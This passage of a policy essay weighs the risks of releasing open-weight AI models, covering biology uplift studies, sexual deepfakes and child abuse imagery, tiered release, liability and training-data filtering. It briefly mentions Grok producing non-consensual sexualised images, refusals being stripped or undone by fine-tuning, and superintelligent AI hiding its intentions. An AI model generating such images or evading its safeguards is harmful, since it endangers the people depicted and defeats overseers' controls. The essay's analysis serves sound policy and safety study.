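Dario Amodei disputed the July open letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, arguing that defence could take much longer than attack. In the statement Anthropic published, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. He said defence would take years even in the best case, and drew a comparison with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

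Commey did not design the calculation for pandemics, but it shows how much slow defence matters. If protection takes two years on average instead of five months, even an unlimited head start for defenders succeeds only about 34% of the time at the same attacker rate. A release that nobody can recall would also do far more harm. Both changes favour controlled access.

A pandemic would also take freedom from many more people than a cyberattack would. Infected people may die, and even those who never catch the virus can lose much of their freedom, as they did in 2020 when governments closed schools and ordered healthy people to stay at home. A hospital or town can't avoid that risk by maintaining its own systems well.

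Defenders also have some advantages. Some defences, such as good ventilation, masks and early detection of outbreaks, work against many diseases and can be in place before anyone knows which one is coming. AI may also speed up vaccine design, though it can do less to shorten trials and manufacturing. And unlike a cyberattack, a biological attack requires laboratory work, with materials and skills that a chatbot can't supply.

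The main dispute is over how much AI helps with that physical work. AI appears strong on written tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) gave expert virologists difficult practical questions in their own specialities. The experts averaged about 22% with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

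The results were very different in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks resembling steps in working with viruses. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling.

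This trial is the best reason to doubt that a chatbot turns a beginner into a bioweapons maker, because it measured hands-on performance. In Commey's terms, beginners are opportunistic attackers with no substitute, so a release gives them nearly all of *q*, but in this trial *q* was too small to detect. The trial is weaker evidence about a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. That person already has the practical experience the beginners lacked, and might gain much more from a model that answers specialist questions better than most specialists.

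The trial also ran in the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released months after the trial ended. It also found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. Neither finding shows that GLM-5.2 would help a beginner in a laboratory, but the trial's reassuring result applies to weaker models than those now available.

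## Sexual deepfakes and the freedom of the people they depict

Sexual deepfakes are already common, while the biological attacks people fear most may never happen. Openly released image models have been in wide use since 2022, and people have used them to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. If open release reduces the freedom of third parties, there should be some evidence of it among the people depicted.

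Suppose a teacher is thinking of standing for her town council. Someone who dislikes her takes her photograph from the school's website, uses an AI tool to turn it into a sexual picture and sends it round the town. She decides not to stand. A friend who had the same plan hears about it and decides not to stand either, although nobody has made a picture of her. The teacher has clearly lost something because of what another person did to her. It is harder to say what the friend has lost, and many more people may be in the friend's position.

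### From a published model to someone's photograph

Image models can't produce a likeness of most people on their own. Users of open models solved this by training small add-on files, known as LoRAs, on photographs of a particular person. Anyone who downloads the file can then make as many pictures of that person as they like on their own computer.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted such files on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", almost all of them for making realistic pictures of identifiable people. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Hawkins and colleagues also checked 15,349 versions of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by hand and found 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% of them women. One of the "celebrities" on Civitai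 had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These are counts of tools and don't measure the number of sexual pictures or victims. Someone who downloads a file may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and inferred sexual purposes from labels. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and very few had more explicit tags. But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The ban applied mainly to the sample pictures on the site, so a model with non-sexual samples could stay up whatever else it could produce.

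Sharing sites have some power as gatekeepers. Of the 810 Stable Diffusion versions that depicted real people, Civitai hosted 799. Hugging Face, whose rules forbade depicting people without their consent, hosted 11, though the two sites also attract different users. Civitai was much stricter about children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making realistic pictures of them. Such models circulate elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it taken down. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, some of which offenders had trained on pictures of identified victims, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

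Someone who wants a sexual picture of a neighbour can ask for one on a forum without training a model himself. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous site 4chan and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos that users had made with AI. Almost 56% depicted people who weren't celebrities. Earlier research had put that share at 4.7%, but it covered a forum that allowed only depictions of celebrities, so the comparison exaggerates the change. A small group made much of the material for other users, and its most active member produced 780 items.

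He can also use a "nudify" service, a website or app that turns a clothed photograph into a nude one. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post on the social network X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see their neighbour without clothes. Many users are children themselves. The IWF reports that in South Korea, where a wave of deepfakes hit more than 200 schools and universities in 2024, over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. These attackers are opportunistic, and few of them would have learned to edit photographs well enough to make such images by hand.

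### Pictures of children

In its latest count, covering the first half of 2026, IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse imagery. That was 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which IWF had recorded age and sex.

The growth rate depends on what is counted. AI-generated child sexual abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Images and videos together rose by only 14% that year, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491 (The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026)). Analysts label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably miss some. AI material is still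 a small part of the abuse imagery IWF handles.

Some of these pictures show real people. The IWF writes about a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser took pictures of her when she was a small child. Offenders have since trained models on those pictures and given the models away. Olivia had no part in this, and nobody can recall the models.

Children in Britain can also ask IWF and the helpline Childline to get sexual images of themselves removed. In the first six months of 2026 they made 420 reports about images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

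### Which tool made the picture

The 4chan study provides the most direct evidence about open models. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model produced each image or video. It attributed about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open video model. The detector can misidentify the model, and the 42% excludes other open image models such as Flux.

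IWF's analysts call open models the "tool of choice" for people who make abuse imagery of children. On the forums they watch, offenders warn one another against hosted tools because a provider could identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use these tools. Without open models, some of these offenders would probably have used older software, but it is unlikely that all of them would have moved to a service that keeps records. For this group, the privacy of a downloaded model is a large part of what open release adds.

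Yet a hosted model caused the most notorious scandal. On December 29, 2025, X began letting users alter photographs with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period were sexualised. It estimated a total of 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children, a figure extrapolated from 101 in the sample (The New York Times, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*).

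These totals are far larger than the 24,105 items from 4chan, but the counts aren't equivalent. Many of Grok's pictures put people in bikinis, while the 4chan items were sexually explicit. The newspaper also sorted pictures by whether they were sexual, without establishing whether each woman had consented.

Grok spread pictures so quickly partly because it reduced the steps needed to make and publish them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process as finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private and then publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with one public reply. The older process gave people time to reconsider, though it also allowed them to make pictures that their targets never discovered.

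X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14, according to Newswav, but the abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues sampled about 50,000 public conversations from February 19 to March 27 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of them, Grok had fulfilled a request to sexualise a real person without consent. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets. Comparing this 3% with the earlier 65% doesn't show how much the restrictions reduced abuse, because the 65% covers all sexualised images and the 3% covers only those that met a much narrower definition.

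X hosts Grok, so it could restrict the tool for everyone. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, cannot do this for downloaded copies. But X had not yet restricted Grok in the first two weeks, so this ability did little for the people depicted then. Restricting the tool also does not remove images already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the sample were still accessible on X on January 15. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none of them within three weeks but quickly removed those reported as copyright breaches.

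Photo editing provides another baseline. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before 2022, and members of early deepfake forums used face-swapping programs. Both methods took skill, which kept the number of producers small and is one reason the fakes mostly depicted famous women. School pupils also had the motive to make fakes of their classmates then, but they were seldom able to.

The release of Flux in August 2024 offers a rough test of whether a new open model adds to the problem or only replaces an older tool. If users had just switched from Stable Diffusion, the total number of new celebrity models on Civitai each month should have stayed about the same. Instead, it jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 by December. Civitai was also growing, so Flux may not explain the whole increase, but it seems to have done more than replace the older tool.

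Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image generators had added a great deal to this danger, and the later evidence mostly supports them. The evidence is strongest for explicit pictures and child abuse imagery, whose makers most want to avoid a provider's records. It is weaker for nudify services. Users reach these through a website, as they would a hosted model, and nobody can tell from the front page whether the operator is running a published model or something else.

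### Stated fear and changed behaviour

Whether these pictures have narrowed people's lives depends on how people respond to them. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing real intimate photographs as well as fakes. The harms included distress, isolation and a break in victims' social lives. A girl whose classmates made nude pictures of her when she was 14 said that a fake brings "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo". Her remark suggests that findings about real photographs are relevant to fakes, but one person's experience can't show how relevant.

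There is far more evidence that people who haven't been targets worry about sexual deepfakes than that they change their behaviour because of them. *Harm without limits* brings together findings from the girls' charity Girlguiding, the UK Safer Internet Centre and the Children's Commissioner for England. It also includes a Canadian survey of people whose abusers had photographed or filmed them as children.

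| Source | Who | Finding | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girlguiding, 2024 | Girls and young women aged 11 to 21 | 59% were concerned that someone might use AI to fake images of them or impersonate them | Fear |
| UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026 | Young people | 60% worried that someone might use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them | Fear |
| UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026 | Aged 13 to 17 | 12% had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others | Experience of others' misuse |
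| Canadian Centre for Child Protection, 2017 | Survivors of recorded abuse | Nearly 70% constantly feared that someone would recognise them, and for 30% it had happened | Fear and experience, before generative AI |
| Children's Commissioner, 2025 | Girls in England | Some had cut back their presence online to stay safe | Behaviour |

Only the last row describes people giving something up because of nudification tools. The Commissioner compared this to "girls avoiding walking home alone at night". But IWF mentions only "instances" of this behaviour, which does not show how common it is. None of these findings show how many women have left journalism or politics, or how many pupils have changed school, because of deepfakes.

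The 59% can't be used in place of the missing figure, because a worried girl may go on posting exactly as before, and a woman who already avoids the risk by never posting photographs may tell a survey that she isn't worried.

Some of the pressure to withdraw comes from official advice. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or to share them only in private groups. The advice is sensible for any one family, but it means that people who did nothing wrong have to change their behavior because of what others might do.

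### The friend who did not stand

On a strict negative view, the teacher's friend has lost no freedom, because nobody prevented her from standing for the council and she made up her own mind. Oberdiek and Ferretti would say she has lost some, for the same reasons as the reporter whose articles put her private life at risk. Unlike the neighbour who never hears of the flaw in her hospital's software, the friend knows about the danger and has changed her life because of it. The claim that she has lost freedom is therefore much easier to accept than the claim that pure risk takes freedom away.

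The friend has given up what she wanted to do, so she has lost more than someone who takes a precaution like locking a door. That takes a second, and the owner can still use the house afterwards. Voters lose as well, since they can't elect someone who isn't on the ballot. And because the targets are so often women, their withdrawal would leave a council with fewer women on it, even if the culprits never meant to influence an election.

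A better objection is that the friend may have misjudged the danger. If the teacher's enemy acted from a private grudge and nobody else in town would do such a thing, she could have stood safely. She still lost the chance to serve, but partly because of her own mistake. If every decision made out of fear counted as freedom taken by open models, the count would rise whenever a newspaper exaggerated the threat. It makes more sense to count withdrawal as a loss caused by misuse only when the fear is reasonable on the evidence the person has. The friend's fear probably was reasonable, since there had been a case in her own town.

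Including women who withdraw because they have heard about sexual deepfakes of others can greatly change the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 women are thinking of standing for councils. Five become targets and withdraw, and another 50 withdraw because they have heard about such cases. Counting only the targets misses 50 of the 55 women who withdrew. If 40 of those 50 would have withdrawn anyway because of what they had read about Grok, open models account for at most the other 10.

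No detector can make that division in real life, because a decision not to stand carries no trace of the model that made the picture, even though the picture itself may. The friend probably doesn't know which kind of tool the teacher's enemy used, either. Researchers could ask women why they withdrew and what they had heard, and could compare places before and after a widely reported case. Even then, they would learn more about the effect of deepfakes in general than about that of publishing weights.

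There is good evidence that open models have helped people harm those they depict in sexual deepfakes, and some evidence that girls have withdrawn from public life online in response to nudification tools. The number who have withdrawn is unknown, as is the number who would have done so without open models.

### From pictures to hacking and biology

Some of what happened with image models is likely to happen with other models. Users altered the image models to do what the developers or sharing sites had forbidden, then shared the altered versions. This let many unskilled people use the work of a few skilled ones. The same could happen with hacking tools, and attackers who want privacy have the same reason as these offenders to avoid hosted models.

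The rate at which people misuse AI models to make sexual deepfakes can't be used to predict how often they would misuse them for hacking hospitals or for biological attacks. Making a deepfake requires one photograph and hardly ever fails in a way that protects the victim, while the other two can fail in many more ways. The motives also differ, so we can learn almost nothing about how many people would start an epidemic from the number of teenagers who would make a fake nude of a classmate.

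Image models also differ from hacking models in their use for defence, and this difference weakens the case for releasing them openly. A hospital can use a hacking model to find its own flaws, but the teacher can't protect herself by downloading an image generator. Open image models mainly benefit other people, such as artists and designers. Those benefits are real, and most of the versions that Hawkins and colleagues examined by hand were neither for sexual content nor for depicting real people. In Hansson's terms, though, it is hard to see what the teacher gets from the practice that endangers her.

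*Deepfakes on Demand* appeared in 2025, more than two years after people began sharing celebrity models on Civitai, and by then users had downloaded them millions of times. NTIA had warned that evidence might come this late. This order of events may be the most useful lesson for other dual-use models. The same delay would do far more harm with a model that could help start a pandemic.

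## What would make a release acceptable to the people it endangers

Nobody asked the women on Civitai whether they accepted the risk, but requiring everyone's consent in advance would not work for other models. If each person a release might endanger could veto it, one person among millions could keep the model from everyone else, including the hospital that needed it to fix its network, and the rule would itself take away a great deal of freedom.

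A laboratory can still ask what it would have to offer so that the people at risk had no good reason to object. The theories of freedom suggest four conditions:

1. They share fairly in the benefits. Hansson's test applies to each person at risk, so the village clinic's patients must gain as well as the city hospital's.
2. The risk to each of them has a limit. Ferretti holds that people owe one another a certain measure of overall freedom, so large gains to others can't justify just any danger to one person.
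3. They can contest the decision. Republicans would otherwise call the release arbitrary, so somebody has to hear their objections and be able to change the outcome.
4. They get redress if they are harmed. Like Bazargan-Forward's careless construction worker, the laboratory may owe compensation even though someone else did the damage.

Meeting one condition can't always make up for failing another. Money can help a patient whose operation is cancelled, but it is no use to someone who dies in a pandemic. When the possible harm is that large, whether a release is acceptable depends almost entirely on the limit.

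Existing and proposed arrangements differ in who decides and in what they give a third party.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What a third party gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | The developer, unless a regulator sets a pass mark | A better-informed decision, and a limit on the risk if a bad result can stop the release |
| Tiered release | The developer, ideally using thresholds from public institutes | A limit on who can get the most dangerous models |
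| A delay for selected partners | The developer | Safer software, if the partners fix what she depends on |
| A licence that forbids harmful uses | The developer | Usually nothing she can enforce |
| Developer liability | A court, after the harm | Money, if she can prove her case |

### Testing and tiered release

The two sides come closest to agreeing about testing. Amodei wants to make it mandatory. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary favouring open release, would accept a requirement that developers get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and record why they decided to publish. But it would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if its risk was unacceptable and nothing less burdensome would deal with it.

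Testers also have to examine the version of the model that attackers will use. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained it to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI made this decision without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests of another model with its refusals removed. In the cases tried, that model gave no useful dual-use information.

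*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), an earlier report by the same three researchers, proposes a tiered scheme in which developers could publish a model only as openly as they could show to be safe. Most models could stay open. Above a certain threshold, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as they apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. The researchers accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

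The sandbox is safer for third parties than the restricted download, because a single approved researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. The scheme gives roles to developers, evaluators and governments, but the people at risk have to rely on those bodies to speak for them. This protection is especially weak for patients whose government has no part in the decision.

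DeepSeek adopted its own tiers in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

- If a model is weaker than the strongest open model, DeepSeek may publish it after the usual safety tests.
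- If it matches or beats the strongest open model but not the best hosted ones, it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- If it reaches the level of the best hosted models, DeepSeek may publish it only with documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek tests these models without the filters that protect its hosted service. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve releases in the upper two tiers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's own teams and that it invites outside experts only when necessary.

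The baseline for these tiers also moves. If a rival publishes a better hacking model, a DeepSeek model that needed the committee's approval last week may not need it this week, although the neighbour whose hospital runs unpatched software is no safer. A fixed ceiling would avoid this, but a company that kept to one while its rivals did not would lose customers and give the neighbour only a little more time.

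### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai alone chose how long to hold back GLM-5.3's weights and which security partners would get early access. But Axios reports that the company also offered to have a GLM model scan code for bugs for volunteers and others who maintain open-source software. If a hospital runs that software and installs the fix, its patients benefit from the scan without knowing about it.

In Commey's illustrative model, a two-week head start is seldom enough time for repairs. The delay also covered only the largest version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before those weights were released, says that Z.ai had already published the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, the version used in Anthropic's $20 attack on Chrome.

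A delay would do more for patients if it ended when the partners had fixed the serious flaws they found, instead of on a set date. It would still need a final deadline, or one slow supplier could hold up the release indefinitely.

### Licences and lawsuits

Licences can forbid harmful uses, but this may achieve little. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, and the Chinese military allegedly used the models anyway, as Özcan and colleagues note. A licence is an agreement between developer and user, so enforcing it is normally up to the developer. The stranger's victims can already sue him, so a licence that let them do so wouldn't solve their problem, which is finding him. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use them for.

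Developer liability is the only arrangement in the table that could compensate the woman for her cancelled operation. AI Frontiers objects that this is unfair to open developers, because they would face uncertain liability for the actions of people they can't supervise. Courts or legislators could partly answer this objection by specifying in advance which precautions are enough.

It is harder to prove which losses the release caused. In the earlier example with invented figures, attackers used an open model to close 20 hospitals, and 7 of those closures would not have happened without its release. If nobody can tell which 7, the patients of each hospital can show only a 35% chance that it would have stayed open without the release. A court that requires a chance of more than 50% would reject all 20 claims, and the laboratory would pay nothing. If the laboratory instead paid 35% of the losses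 at each hospital, and the closures were equally costly, its total payment would equal the harm that the release added.

A compensation fund could pay victims without a separate lawsuit over each attack. The United States already has one for people injured by certain vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for it, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Free downloads involve no sale to tax, so a government would have to charge the developers or the companies that rent out computers to run the models.

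### Models that never learned

A laboratory can also limit the risk by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They listed terms from papers on dual-use topics and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. Their stricter filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. Another version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

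O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, but no worse than an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. More importantly for open release, the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Attackers can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics.

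O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 producing the fairly harmless documents and questions that O'Brien's team used in its tests. Filtering should therefore hold back an amateur much more than a government.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when a question came with the relevant scientific abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, made supplied text less effective, but no model withstood retraining and supplied text together. However, an attacker who has to find the right paper has already done some of the work, so the model adds less.

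The method looks less promising for hacking and deepfakes. A hacker can give the model the faulty program and the published fix, as the testers do in ExploitBench. The skill of finding flaws may also be hard to separate from the skill of exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained its model to find flaws, and that the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. For a deepfake, the missing material may be only a few photographs of the teacher.

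Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM that tries to avoid this by giving the model a small removable module for each dual-use subject. The virology module, for example, learns from all the virology text in training, while the rest of the model learns from only some of it. The developer can later delete the module, which removes much of what the model knew about virology. The developer could then publish the reduced model and host the complete one for approved researchers.

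With models of 800 million weights, GRAM came close to matching separate filtered models trained for each of five combinations of subjects, using a fifth of the computation. It did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. In that test, the GRAM model was about as good on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while a filtered model was about as good as one 85% of the way through. The GRAM model therefore still had some knowledge of those subjects, though part of its performance reflects general skill with language.

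The separation improved as the models grew, but the largest had 5 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 has about 150 times as many. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also attacked their models with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as in the longest attacks on the filtered models. They say a clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

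### Checks outside the model

Some protections work whichever model an attacker uses. Someone who wants to build a virus from a genetic sequence would usually order the DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of these orders because AI makes expert knowledge easier to get.

Screening DNA orders can also catch people who learned from a closed model or a textbook, and it still works after the weights are public. It restricts everyone else very little, since a biologist may wait longer for an order but can still use the model. But it fails if the attacker finds one supplier that doesn't screen or can make the DNA without a supplier.

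AI Frontiers makes a similar case for spreading responsibility. Banks can block suspicious payments, for example, and fertiliser sellers can watch for bomb-makers. But third parties may end up paying for these protections. If open release forces the village clinic to buy better security, its patients bear part of the cost of a decision they had no say in. Developers could make open release fairer by paying for some of the protection.

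### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and a 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 but left the duties for general-purpose models in force (Botmonster Tech, *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026*, 2026). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

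The Act exempts open-source models from only some of its requirements. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

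The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) criticised the threshold because Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B fell below it despite outperforming ChatGPT-3.5. Image generators usually take far less computation to train than the largest language models, so these duties are unlikely to help the teacher.

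The Act limits some risks to third parties and lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, but it does not provide third parties with compensation.

No US federal law requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights. The government set up a voluntary review of new frontier models in 2026, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American companies' open-weight models are exempt. The White House also had no plans to publish the review's framework, which would make it hard for outsiders to contest. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents,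 with no exception for open weights.

Any American licensing system would also have to deal with free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into such a system anyway. Such protections usually help the applicant, for instance by giving a laboratory a quick appeal if the government refuses permission. A patient would instead need the right to challenge a permission that the government had granted.

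*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far allowed their main releases. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but they mostly cover matters such as censorship and users' rights, and are most developed for services hosted in China. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that in July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. Such restrictions might protect third parties abroad, but they could not vote for the restrictions or appeal against a decision.

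### Waiting for the first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the writer Scott Alexander says he would campaign for restrictions in advance only where waiting for a first, limited disaster would be too late. He would include superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win outright. But he expects criminal hacking to cause billions of dollars of damage and then a panicked ban, long before the internet collapses.

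Alexander applies the same reasoning to biology. Most bioterrorists are bad at bioterrorism, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. The first AI-assisted attack might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would act.

This depends on the warning coming in time, as Alexander concedes. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the deadliness of an attack every four months. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly would take about three years. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance that nobody will attempt one in that time. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more common, and at one a year the chance of no attempt falls to 5%. But an attack may not serve as a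 warning if investigators can't tell that the attacker used AI.

A ban also comes too late for models that are already public, and some people could train the most dangerous of them further. Özcan and colleagues therefore argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

A ban that follows the first wave of attacks can protect later potential victims, but not a patient already harmed, who under present law may get no compensation either. Alexander can reply that an earlier campaign for a ban would have failed and so would not have saved her, since the supporters of open weights are too strong to defeat in advance. That may be a good reason for campaigners to wait, but it doesn't excuse a laboratory, which can test, filter or delay its own model without winning a political fight.

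Events since August have only partly tested the prediction. AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, yet Alibaba was still releasing new open models in December, according to TechNode. Perhaps the damage was too small or too hard to trace to open models, or perhaps governments react less strongly than Alexander thinks.

If Alexander is right about the panic, users of open models also have a reason to accept precautions before a disaster happens. Özcan and colleagues fear that one serious misuse could end open release altogether, and AI Frontiers supports early outside testing partly because it would make an overbroad reaction less likely. A frightened government is unlikely to distinguish carefully between a hacking model and a small one that reads scans for a rural clinic, so a ban after a disaster could take away much more of users' freedom than earlier tests and delays would.
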